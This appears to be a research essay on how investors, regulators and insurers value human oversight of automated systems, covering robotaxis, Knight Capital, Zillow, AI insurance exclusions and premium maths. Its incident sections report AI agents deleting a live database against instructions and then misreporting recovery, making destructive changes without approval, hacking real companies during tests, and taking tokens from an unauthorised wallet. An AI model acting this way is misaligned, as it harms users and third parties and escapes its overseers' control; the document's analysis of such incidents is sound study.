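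Waymo's case for driving without supervisors rests on its safety record. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, it reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, than comparable human drivers. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioning that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so a record built up over years may not describe the current version.

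A good average also didn't stop regulators from restricting Waymo over a specific weakness. On 11 November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways and called them an "imminent hazard". Three cars had driven into a closed construction area, and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. There were no injuries or collisions. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents and changed its software, but the problem came back. It has now stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide and continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it has brought back human supervisors only on the roads where regulators had lost confidence in its cars.

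Investors don't seem to have lowered their valuation of Waymo because of this. On 4 December, Fóri (2026) reported in *Alphabet* that talks were under way about a sale of employees' shares that would value Waymo at $140 billion, 11% more than in February. According to Eastmoney's *Waymo洽谈员工股份出售计划 交易估值或达1400亿美元* (2026), the talks are at an early stage and cover about $500 million of shares. The valuation might have been higher without the freeway ban, and Waymo grew from 400,000 rides a week to more than 500,000 between the two dates.

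Alphabet's share price can't show how investors value removing safety drivers from Waymo's cars, because changes in Alphabet's other businesses can outweigh Waymo's entire value. Alphabet lost $482 billion of market value in one day in October, nearly four times Waymo's February valuation, and analysts attributed the fall to its search business. Waymo's first loan is a little more informative. Lenders provided $5 billion in October at a reported 5.25 percentage points over the benchmark interest rate (Dina, 2026, *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*). They were willing to lend to a company without safety drivers, but they charged about $260 million a year more than the benchmark. Some of that must reflect Waymo's losses and its plans for rapid growth, and there is no similar loan to a robotaxi company with safety drivers to compare it with.

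### Cruise loses its permit

Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, was valued by investors at about $30 billion in 2021 and was Waymo's main rival until 2023. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A safety driver would almost certainly have kept the car still.

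Cruise met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said that Cruise had shown it footage only up to the first stop, and that the department had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had played the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for the company, found that staff had tried to play the whole video but had connection problems, and that they did not point out the dragging. On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless rides across the country. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. Reuters reported in early 2024 that Cruise had cut its internal share price by more than half.

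It is hard to say how much of this loss came from the crash and how much from the concealment. California let Cruise keep operating for 22 days after the crash and suspended it after seeing the full footage. That timing suggests the concealment mattered more, but officials had also just learned that the car had behaved much worse than they thought. In their order, they stated both that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

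The concealment probably did more lasting damage. Cruise could fix the software fault, and recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to do so. The direct costs were also small for a company of its size. It reportedly paid the pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million, and it was fined about $2 million for failing to report the crash properly. Cruise lost billions in value because it could no longer operate, and to get its permits back it had to persuade officials who no longer trusted what it said about its cars. In November 2024, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash.

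The scandal also drew attention to how many people Cruise needed. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers per car, and that staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Vogt answered that cars received remote help 2–4% of the time, and Cruise told CNBC that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. These figures can all be true. The 1.5 includes all operations staff, even those who had nothing to do with remote help, while the ratio Cruise gave CNBC includes only assistants on duty. A desk staffed day and night needs at least four employees, so Waymo's 70 desks would mean about 300 people, or 0.1 per car. An investor who compared that 0.1 with Cruise's 1.5 would greatly exaggerate the difference between the companies.

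General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. By then Cruise had resumed driving in a few cities with safety drivers, so bringing the supervisors back had not been enough to save the business.

### Paying for removal or for proof

Investors seem to reward robotaxi companies for removing supervisors once the cars seem safe, but the value can vanish when regulators stop believing the company. Waymo and Cruise fit this pattern fairly well. Tesla fits less well, because its shares rose in January when safety was far from proven. Its small Austin fleet had reported nine crashes in six months, even with monitors on board, according to Bloomberg News. Investors were paying for the hope that the cars would be safe, before Tesla had removed much supervision.

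The sample is also too small to establish how investors value removing supervisors. Only Tesla has a share price that visibly responds to its robotaxis, and there is only one dated instance of it removing supervisors from rides with paying passengers. The valuations of Waymo and Cruise came from occasional deals among a few investors or from the companies' own estimates. Cruise's collapse also had other causes, including its high costs and Waymo's lead. General Motors' share price is little help, because Cruise's permit suspension fell on the day General Motors reported quarterly results and a union extended a strike to one of its largest plants.

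None of the three cases shows that investors think supervision is worthless. In the illustration, a safety driver adds about $2 a mile, enough to make the business unprofitable, while remote assistance costs a few cents. Waymo's investors have financed its expansion with remote assistants in place. Supervising a settlement agent or a loan system could be similarly inexpensive if one person can answer questions from many agents. But a car that is unsure can often stop and wait for help, whereas an agent that is confident about a mistaken $1,800 payment to a customer will send it without asking anyone.

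## How do share prices react when an automated system causes harm?

On 1 August 2012, trading software at the US stockbroker Knight Capital sent millions of orders that no customer had placed. The company lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, and its shares fell by three-quarters in two days. We can learn less about investors from the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026, because most happened at companies that were too large for the loss to matter or had no publicly traded shares.

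### Knight Capital in 2012

The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to one server that missed a software update. Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of Knight's eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 and that could no longer detect when an order was complete. New orders activated it on 1 August, and the software made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

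Knight had no second technician review the installation, and the SEC concluded that a double-check could have prevented the disaster. Live supervision also failed. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior employees saw a huge position building on a monitoring screen. The screen did not show the account's $2 million limit, and the software that sent the orders was not connected to that limit. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse.

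The double-check would have been cheap. If it cost $200 and caught 60% of such mistakes, it would have been worth doing even if only one installation in 1.4 million led to a loss of this size.

Knight's shares closed at $10.33 on 31 July, $6.94 on 1 August and $2.58 on 2 August, a fall of 75%. The S&P 500 fell about 1% over the same two days, so the abnormal return was roughly −74%. The usual CAR formula adds the daily abnormal returns together, which would give −95%. This exaggerates the loss because the second day's percentage applies to a price that had already fallen by a third. The difference is small when returns are small.

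Knight's shares never recovered. On 6 August, investors rescued the company with $400 million in exchange for securities convertible into shares at $1.50 each, which left existing shareholders with little more than a quarter of the company. The trading firm Getco later agreed to a merger that valued Knight at $3.75 a share, 64% below the price before the accident. Knight also paid $12 million to settle the SEC's case, according to Finextra.

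Knight's shareholders lost about $760 million in two days, $300 million more than the trading loss. They had good reason to expect further losses, since the company needed emergency money and its customers could send their orders elsewhere. The fall in the share price therefore doesn't show that investors were penalising Knight for its missing checks. The SEC didn't publish its account of the second technician and the unread emails until 14 months later, after Knight had merged with Getco.

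### Zillow in 2021

Zillow, a US property website, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell them. It based its offers on an algorithm and on the judgment of human pricing analysts. In early 2021, it was buying fewer homes than planned.

Shareholders who later sued Zillow allege that managers responded by automatically raising the prices that the algorithm and the analysts had set. Their *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the analysts were "routinely overruled" by add-ons of up to 7%. One former analyst recalled that the system added $75,000 to his $800,000 price for a house. He could change other values in the spreadsheet but not the add-on. By his account, the add-ons applied to about 10% of offers at first and 90% by September. Analysts still reviewed every price, but their review no longer limited what Zillow paid.

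Zillow's managers used automation to override the people who were supposed to check prices, so the case is more than a failure of unsupervised software. Former employees blamed "the overexuberance of human managers" more than the algorithm. Purchases rose from 1,856 homes in the first quarter to 9,680 in the third. Zillow credited better pricing models, and analysts at several banks repeated this explanation approvingly. If the shareholders are right, the growth these analysts praised came partly from disabling a human check.

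The losses became public in stages.

| Date in 2021 | News | Change in Zillow's class A shares |
|---|---|---|
| 4 October | Bank analysts warn that Zillow overpaid for homes around Phoenix | −6.3% |
| 18 October | Zillow pauses purchases and cites a backlog of renovations | −9.4% |
| 1–2 November | Reports that most of its homes are worth less than it paid | −19.1% |
| 3 November | First trading after Zillow announces that it will close the business | −23.0% |

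Zillow's shares recovered from their October falls, and by 29 October they were 24% above their close on the day of the pause, perhaps because investors believed that Zillow's only problem was a shortage of builders. They then fell 37.7% in three trading days, while the S&P 500 rose 1.2%. If the shares usually moved in line with the market, the abnormal return was about −39%. They ended 2022 at about $31, after rising interest rates had hurt property companies. At the end of 2024, they were still a third below their 29 October price.

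Zillow expected to write down the value of its homes by up to $569 million, according to National Mortgage News' *Zillow shares plunge as investors digest home-flipping halt*. Its market value fell by roughly $9.5 billion over three days, about 17 times as much. Most of the fall probably reflects the end of the home-buying business, which investors had expected to provide much of the company's future growth. Investors learned most of the details about the overruled analysts from press reports published afterwards.

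In the lawsuit, Zillow argued that news and analyst reports had quantified its forecasting problems seven times "without any stock price reaction" (Real Estate News, *Heavy-hitters back Zillow’s SCOTUS petition in securities case*, 2026). Zillow had an interest in arguing this, because it wanted to show that its earlier statements had not misled investors. But if the argument is correct, investors paid little attention to the model's error rate until the errors caused a loss.

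In *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024), the judge cited a statistically significant share-price reaction on 1–2 November 2021, was not persuaded that the later disclosures had no effect on the price, and let the shareholders sue as a group. The Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal on 5 October 2026 (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*). Three weeks later, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million, subject to court approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). The settlement adds more than a third to the write-downs, five years after the event, so investors could not have seen the full cost in the company's 2021 results.

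### Amazon's outages and Replit's deleted database

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, suffered an outage after engineers let its AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS* summarises the Financial Times' account, in which Kiro chose to fix a problem by deleting and rebuilding the environment it was working in. Such a change normally needed several people's approval, but Kiro had inherited the permissions of the engineer it was working for, which were broader than intended and let it proceed without anyone else's approval.

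Amazon called this user error, and AWS publicly rebutted the newspaper's report, according to GeekWire. For oversight, the dispute over blame matters less than the fact that a destructive change went through without the approvals meant to stop it, whether the fault lay with the agent or with the engineer who gave it too much access.

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported further outages, this time at Amazon's online shop. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) says a briefing note for engineers described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to Fortune (2026), CNBC reported that Amazon removed the reference to AI before the engineers' meeting. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers would now need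 a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes, and that Amazon had cut more than 30,000 jobs since October 2025.

Amazon disputed most of this. It said publicly that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that the cause was unrelated to AI. Fortune (2026) reported on 11 March that Amazon also denied that AI had written the code involved in any of the incidents, or that junior engineers needed senior approval for AI-assisted changes. The newsletter Last Week in AWS pointed out that mandatory review, which AWS had proposed after the earlier outages, depends on the kind of staff Amazon had been dismissing. Because the press report of a new sign-off rule is disputed, an investor could not safely treat the rule as a change in how Amazon works.

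Amazon's share price can't show how much investors cared about the outages, because even a perfectly informed market would not visibly react to such a small direct loss. The company's yearly sales are around $700 billion, or $80 million an hour. If an outage stopped all of Amazon's sales for six hours and no customer came back later to buy, the company would lose about $480 million in revenue, or 0.02% of a market value of $2 trillion. Ordinary daily trading moves the shares by far more than that. The real outages were much more limited, and AWS said that one of its two incidents affected a single service in parts of mainland China.

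Replit, whose AI agent builds software for its customers, had a more dramatic failure in July 2025. The software investor Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build an application and had repeatedly told it to stop making changes. It deleted his live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him he could not restore the data. The agent could still change the database without Lemkin's approval, so his instruction was not a real check. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones, a limit set in advance.

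Replit had no publicly traded shares, but investors valued it at $3 billion in a funding round that September, up from about $1.2 billion in 2023. They evidently did not regard the deletion as a serious threat to the company. The higher valuation doesn't show that they ignored the incident, because Replit's revenue had also grown enormously since 2023. They may have asked about database controls before investing, or paid slightly less than they otherwise would have.

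### AI models that broke into real companies

Between July and September 2026, three large AI developers disclosed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models attacked outside systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

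In Anthropic's cases, isolation from the internet was supposed to be the main protection. When that failed, the models could carry out attacks without human approval. At least some of the harm fell on the companies whose systems the models entered, which had not agreed to take part in the tests.

Anthropic had no publicly traded shares at the time. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, did, but their daily prices are poor evidence of what investors thought. A one-day abnormal return has to be about twice its usual standard deviation to be distinguishable from chance. If that standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points, a company worth $2 trillion would have to lose about $60 billion in market value for the reaction to be detectable. Neither Meta nor Google was likely to owe anything close to that for the break-ins. Investors may also have expected the later disclosures after reading the earlier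 ones.

OpenAI disclosed a smaller case. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal research model that needed digital tokens to test a trading app. When it failed to get them for free, it took them from a wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens belonged to a test network and had little real-world value. Taking them without permission would matter a great deal if the wallet held a customer's savings, but a direct loss this small gives investors almost nothing to price.

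### Tokens tied to a single agent

A few AI agents have their own crypto tokens, whose prices track the agent's performance much more closely than Amazon's share price tracks Kiro's. One is AIXBT, the token of an agent of the same name that comments on crypto markets. In March 2025, an attacker got into the agent's control dashboard and queued malicious instructions. The agent then sent away about 55 ether, worth around $100,000, according to the OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025). The queue let the agent carry out transactions directly from social-media posts (Invezz, 2025), a convenience that depended on nobody having to approve them.

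The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* puts the token's fall at more than 21% on the day, to about $0.094. Invezz reports a fall of about 6%. Both figures depend on when the day begins and include movements in the wider crypto market. With about a billion tokens, they imply a loss in total value of $6 million to $25 million, or 60 to 250 times the amount stolen. Holders were clearly worried about more than the missing ether, because the theft showed that an outsider could take control of the agent, the main reason to own the token.

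In February 2026, a token's price rose after a trading agent made a larger mistake. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built the agent, Lobstar Wilde. When a stranger on social media asked it for a small donation, it sent its entire holding of its own token (OECD, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, 2026). No person had to approve the transfer, and nobody could reverse it. Le (2026), in *AI Trading Agent Accidentally Sends Entire $441,780 Memecoin Stack to X User*, reports that the recipient got only about $50,000 for the tokens because few people were buying. The token's price then rose 190%, from $0.0038 to $0.011, as the story spread.

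The 190% figure exaggerates the gain because Le measures it from a low point. A value of $441,780 for 52.43 million tokens implies a price of about $0.0084 at the time of the mistake. From that price, the token fell by more than half, then rose to about 30% above it. Even so, buyers pushed the price up after a failure that would have got a human treasurer dismissed. A token like this earns no profits that a failure could reduce, so its price depends largely on attention. Neither token is a good guide to how shareholders would value human approval at a lender or an insurer.

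### What event studies find

Academic event studies of AI incidents are scarce. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) studies five US companies and finds an average short-term cumulative abnormal return of −21.04%. It also finds that the financial industry as a whole lost 0.13% over three days, and that companies with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than those without them.

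An average fall of 21% is too large to dismiss as ordinary daily noise, but one company could easily account for most of it. If one of the five companies fell 65% and the other four fell 10% each, the average would be −21%. The link with bankruptcy risk may arise because incidents weaken companies, or because companies already in trouble cut the staff and controls that would have prevented the incidents. If the second explanation is right, some of the fall in the share price reflects problems that investors would have discovered anyway. The industry's 0.13% loss is smaller than the typical daily movement in bank shares.

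Research on cyberattacks draws on many more cases, and its results are a reason to distrust small samples. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* examined incidents from 2012 to 2022. It corrected for the unusually high variation in share prices around an incident and for the correlation between different companies' returns, which means the cases are not independent. After these corrections, it found no statistically significant average effect across the market, unlike earlier research.

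Correcting for correlation between companies' returns can make a large difference. Suppose 100 incidents are followed by an average abnormal return of −0.5%, and each company's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the returns are independent, the standard error of the average is 0.2 points, and a result this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. If each pair of returns has a correlation of 0.05, the standard error rises to 0.49 points, and the same result would occur by chance about 31% of the time.

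The benchmark can introduce another error. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) explains that news about one company can move its competitors' shares, using Intel and AMD as an example. If customers had left Knight for a rival broker, the rival's shares might have risen and lifted an index of brokers. Comparing Knight with that index would then have exaggerated Knight's loss. If investors had instead suspected that the rival's software was just as dangerous, both shares would have fallen, and the comparison would have understated the loss. We should expect this second pattern if investors see missing checks as an industry-wide risk, so an industry benchmark can hide the effect a researcher is looking for.

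### Do small reactions mean that investors are wrong?

An incident can cause serious harm without affecting the company's shareholders much. Replit's customer Lemkin had to recover the deleted records himself, and when Amazon's shop goes down, the merchants who sell through it lose sales too. Unless the company compensates these people or they leave, their losses barely reduce its profit. Limited liability also protects shareholders from losses beyond the company's value.

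Investors also cannot react to incidents they never hear about. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) assembled 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. One of these databases is built from news reports, which miss anything a company keeps private. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok argue in *Incident Reporting is Our Shield Against Systemic Stumbles* that such databases also systematically overlook failures in automated trading, where the Knight disaster happened.

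Cyberattacks are better documented than AI agents' mistakes because US companies must report material attacks in a regulatory filing. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) measures returns from the day before each filing to five trading days after it. A company whose AI agent wrongly pays out refunds doesn't have to make this filing unless the mistake is also a cybersecurity incident. It may mention the cost months later, in a quarterly result that reflects many other things.

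But small reactions may also be correct. Lemkin got his data back, OpenAI's model took nearly worthless tokens, and Amazon's outages cost it a tiny fraction of its value. Selling Amazon's shares heavily over the Kiro outage would probably have been a mistake. In the two cases with large direct losses, Knight and Zillow, shares fell sharply. On this evidence, the market does react when an automated system costs shareholders a lot of money.

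This defence holds for direct losses, but a harmless incident can also show that a company's controls are weak. A rational investor should then raise their estimate of the chance of a much worse failure. In a hypothetical example, a near miss doubles that estimate for each of two companies, and investors subtract 20 dollars from a company's value for each dollar of expected yearly loss.

| | Large company | Small company |
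|---|---|---|
| Market value | $1 trillion | $10 billion |
| Cost of a serious failure | $20 billion | $5 billion |
| Yearly chance before the near miss | 1% | 1% |
| Yearly chance after the near miss | 2% | 2% |
| Extra expected loss per year | $200 million | $50 million |
| Fall in market value | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| Fall in share price | 0.4% | 10% |

The large company's shares fall by only 0.4%, even though its investors have taken the warning seriously. Its daily returns have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, so a single fall of that size can't be distinguished from ordinary movement. A researcher would need about 110 independent incidents to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The small company's fall would be visible in a single case, so specialised lenders, brokers and insurers are better to study than Amazon or Alphabet.

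Comparing incidents with and without a human check would take even more cases, about 220 in each group to detect a difference of 0.4 percentage points. *Whose Risks Count?* has enough incidents in total, but it labels them only by type of risk, the AI involved, the kind of impact and the organisation responsible, and not by whether a person was checking the system.

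## How do insurers treat agents that act without human approval?

Before selling a policy, an insurer can ask whether anyone checks an AI agent's work, then charge more or refuse cover if it dislikes the answer. Underwriters, who decide whom an insurer covers and at what price, have begun to ask such questions. But no insurer is known to publish a discount for human approval, and the main US exclusions for AI apply whether or not a person approved the agent's action.

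### Setting a premium

A premium has to cover the claims an insurer expects, its expenses and profit, and a margin for years that turn out much worse than expected. A simple version of the calculation is:

P = (E + k·C) / (1 − x)

P is the yearly premium for one customer, and E is that customer's expected loss. C is the capital the insurer sets aside per customer so it can still pay claims after a very bad year, and k is the yearly return investors want on that capital. x is the share of the premium that goes to expenses and profit.

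Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies that use AI agents, and each has a 1% chance a year of an error that costs $1 million. The expected loss is $10,000 per company. If the errors are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year, and the chance of more than 19 in a year is below 1 in 200. The insurer therefore needs about $9 million of capital on top of the expected claims, or $9,000 per company.

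Now suppose all 1,000 agents run on the same AI model. Half of the expected loss comes from a 1-in-100 chance that a fault in the model costs every customer $500,000 in the same year. The expected loss per customer is still $10,000, but the insurer needs about $495 million of capital to survive the fault. For the table, we assume that investors want a 10% return and that expenses and profit take 25% of the premium.

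| Per customer, per year | Unrelated errors | Half the risk from one shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of capital | $900 | $49,500 |
| Expenses and profit | $3,600 | $19,800 |
| Premium | $14,500 | $79,300 |

Few companies would pay $79,300 a year to avoid an expected loss of $10,000. Even to calculate that premium, the underwriter has to know how likely the fault is. The underwriter would learn very little from five years without a fault, since that would happen 95% of the time if the yearly chance were 1 in 100 and 77% of the time if it were 1 in 20. Many underwriters would therefore rather refuse the risk than guess the probability.

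AI agents resemble the shared-model case. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of the market for access to the large AI models that businesses build on, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Past claims also go out of date quickly, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone was doubling roughly every four months. The report's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents and so benefits if companies think they need it. The other authors come from insurers, brokers, universities, AI developers and research groups, including GovAI.

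An insurer also has trouble telling careful customers from careless ones. Trout and colleagues compare two voice agents that give financial advice, only one of which has strong output filters and appropriate human oversight. The agents may look alike to an underwriter but carry very different risks. If the insurer charges both companies the same premium, the careful one has a reason to leave, and its departure would make the remaining customers riskier on average, a problem called adverse selection. Measuring human oversight reliably would reduce this problem, so insurers have a reason to want the information even before they know how to price it.

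### What the AI exclusions say

Most losses from AI agents would still fall under older policies that never mention AI, which insurers call silent cover. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that silent cover made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. They also quote a warning that insurers often don't know their exposure because they don't ask customers about it. An insurer that doesn't know whether a company uses agents can't have charged it less for having clerks approve the agents' payments.

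Insurers have responded mainly by excluding AI from coverage. The Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard policy wording that many US insurers use. According to Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, ISO introduced a generative AI exclusion in January 2026 for commercial general liability policies, which protect a business when it injures people, damages property, or harms someone through, for example, defamation. Insurers can use form CG 40 47, which removes cover for all three kinds of harm, or form CG 40 48, which removes only the last kind, known as personal and advertising injury.

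ISO defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". An agent built on a language model fits this definition regardless of what a person does with its output. If an agent writes a false statement about a competitor and a clerk approves it for publication, the harm still arises from generative AI. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that courts have not yet settled how broadly AI exclusions apply, so the company might succeed in arguing that the clerk's decision caused the harm instead.

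The ISO forms matter less for agents that handle money. Even without the exclusion, a general liability policy would not normally pay for an $1,800 refund that should have been $180, because the error injured nobody and damaged no property. A business would instead claim on a policy that covers professional mistakes or errors in technology services. Fenwick reports that some insurers now decline to cover AI-generated outputs under the technology policies too, while others add coverage for a defined list of AI risks.

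The broadest exclusions apply to all kinds of AI and harm. AIG and W. R. Berkley are among the insurers that sought approval for such exclusions, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, which says that some would bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Berkley's form PC 51380 is an "absolute" exclusion written for policies that protect directors and officers and policies that cover professional mistakes. Under wording like this, a company cannot restore its cover by hiring a person to approve the agent's actions, because it would still be using AI.

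An absolute exclusion could still encourage oversight indirectly. Suppose shareholders sue a company's directors for letting an agent make loans that nobody checked. Because the claim involves an alleged use of AI, the insurer could refuse to pay, leaving the directors or the company to pay instead. That risk would give them a stronger reason to supervise the agent than if the policy covered them. But the exclusion doesn't show them which checks the insurer thinks are worth having, unlike premiums that vary with the checks a company uses.

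US regulators had approved over 80% of these exclusion forms by spring 2026, according to a report in The Information that Trout and colleagues cite. The applicants included Berkshire Hathaway and Chubb, and TechRepublic's *Insurers Get Risk Averse With AI Coverage* lists Great American alongside AIG and Berkley. The approval rate is a share of forms, not policies, so it doesn't show how many companies have lost cover. Ropes & Gray point out that an insurer with an approved exclusion might not use it.

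Brokers, who earn money by arranging insurance, have objected to the broadest wording. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned in October 2026 that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and called for a more nuanced approach (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). For instance, an exclusion could apply only to payments above a set size that nobody approved. None of the wording described above does this. Insurers have therefore based their exclusions on whether a company uses AI, or on the kind of harm the AI causes, and not on how closely people supervise it.

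### Insurance written for AI

Affirmative AI cover is insurance that expressly promises to pay for stated losses caused by AI. A company can buy it as an addition to an existing policy or as a separate policy. One commercial property firm tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee but had to take out a special policy instead, according to The Star's *Who covers AI business blunders?* (2026).

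Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, covers companies that design or use AI models. Michael von Gablenz, its head of AI insurance, said that no technical method can fully prevent a model from making errors, according to an AFP story in The Star. Specialist firms including Armilla, Corgi, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker offer standalone policies, PYMNTS reports. AIUC combines insurance with audits and certification, as Fortune (2025) reported when the company launched. The insurer CFC adds AI wording to its existing policies for technology errors, professional mistakes and cyberattacks, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

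The most a policy will pay, called its limit, varies widely. Trout and colleagues put the highest limit for standalone AI policies at $50 million, which they consider a tenth to a hundredth of what the largest companies will need. AI cover added to an existing policy can pay far less. The Stack, summarising the Financial Times, describes a $5 million policy for professional errors that would pay only $25,000 for AI problems. The insurer QBE covers fines under the EU's AI Act, but only up to 2.5% of the policy's total limit, or $125,000 on a $5 million policy.

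Armilla, which works through the Lloyd's insurance market in London, generally pays only if it agrees that the AI performed worse than expected over a period of time, so a single mistake may not lead to a payment. The Stack gives the example of an error rate rising from 5% to 15%. Under such a policy, if the error rate of the shop's agent stayed at 5%, the shop could lose $1,620 on one refund, or far more in one afternoon, and have no right to payment. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, reports that some insurers are also experimenting with parametric cover, which pays a preset amount when a specified AI failure occurs.

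Whether human approval can lower the premium depends partly on which errors trigger a payout. If the insurer counts the agent's errors before a clerk reviews its work, the clerk cannchange the probability of a payout, and the insurer has no reason to charge less. If the insurer counts only errors that reach customers, each mistake the clerk catches makes a payout less likely. The published descriptions of Armilla's cover don't make clear which errors it counts.

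Published premiums are even scarcer than published limits, and the closest figures come from potential buyers. In a Geneva Association survey that Trout and colleagues cite, over 90% of business leaders said they needed cover tailored to generative AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Respondents weren't committing to buy, so their answers are weak evidence of what an insurer would charge. The survey also doesn't show whether the companies that want insurance have people checking their AI systems.

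Armilla's approach suggests that insurers can cover agents without requiring prior approval of each action. Phil Dawson, its head of AI policy, said in the same AFP story in The Star that the point of using advanced AI is largely to replace human assistance and oversight. Armilla tests a customer's models for weaknesses and assesses whether the customer's risk management meets international standards. It avoids anything related to medical diagnosis and applications focused on mental health. As reported, those refusals depend on what the system is for, so Armilla would apparently avoid a diagnostic system even if a doctor always checked its results.

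### Does human approval lower the premium?

An insurer that could measure how well human reviewers work could offer a large discount to companies that use them. Suppose reviewers prevent 60% of the losses in the earlier example of 1,000 customers. The premium falls from $14,500 to about $6,100 if the agents' errors are unrelated, and from $79,300 to about $31,700 if the agents share a model. The saving is nearly six times as large in dollars with a shared model because reviewers also reduce the capital the insurer needs for a year when every customer's agent goes wrong at once. They would help less if the shared model's errors were convincing enough to fool reviewers at every company.

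At the 13.6% detection rate from Anthropic's test of paid testers, the premium for unrelated errors would be about $12,600. A careful underwriter who cannot tell good reviewers from poor ones will assume a detection rate closer to the lower one. A customer therefore gets little credit for saying "a human approves every payment" unless it can show how many wrong payments the human stops.

Trout and colleagues propose that underwriters ask whether the system recommends actions or carries them out, and how much human oversight it has. They also want records of how often reviewers override the agent and whether their corrections take effect. An override rate doesn't show what share of errors reviewers catch, since a clerk who rejects 3% of payments may be catching most of the bad ones or almost none. But an override rate of zero over thousands of payments would be a clear warning.

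In one report's pricing formula, the insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the cost of an incident multiplied by its probability and by how much the company uses AI. The insurer then adjusts the result for the system's features, the industry, and the risk that many customers lose money at the same time. Human oversight would belong among the system's features, but the report doesn't give a number for it, so an underwriter would still have to decide how much oversight should change the price.

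EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents create new liability questions for insurers* forecasts that controls over what a shopping agent may buy, and records of its transactions, could become central to underwriting. The Geneva Association reports that some insurers already examine a customer's AI systems and governance before granting cover, much as a technical auditor would. It doesn't report lower premiums for customers that require human approval.

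The insurance broker Lockton warned in November 2026 that transactions by autonomous agents could change underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective, according to *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026). For example, if an agent makes one payment a second and each check takes a minute, a company needs 60 clerks working at once to check every payment. With only six clerks, it must either limit each check to six seconds or let nine in ten payments through unchecked. An insurer that gave a discount just for employing clerks would therefore be rewarding very little oversight.

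We can't tell from Lockton's warning which way prices would move for a particular company. Insurers might charge more for fast agents because people cannot supervise them. They might also stop giving credit for human approval at companies that still have it, and give it instead for limits and automatic checks that work at the agent's speed. These changes would have opposite effects on a company deciding whether to keep its clerks.

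People also introduce risks. In 2024, criminals impersonated senior executives of the engineering firm Arup on fake video calls and tricked an employee in Hong Kong into transferring HK$200 million, about $25 million. Rosanes notes that insurers and the company would probably dispute whether such a transfer was voluntary or fraudulent. An underwriter who has paid claims like this will not assume that adding a person to a payment process makes it safe.

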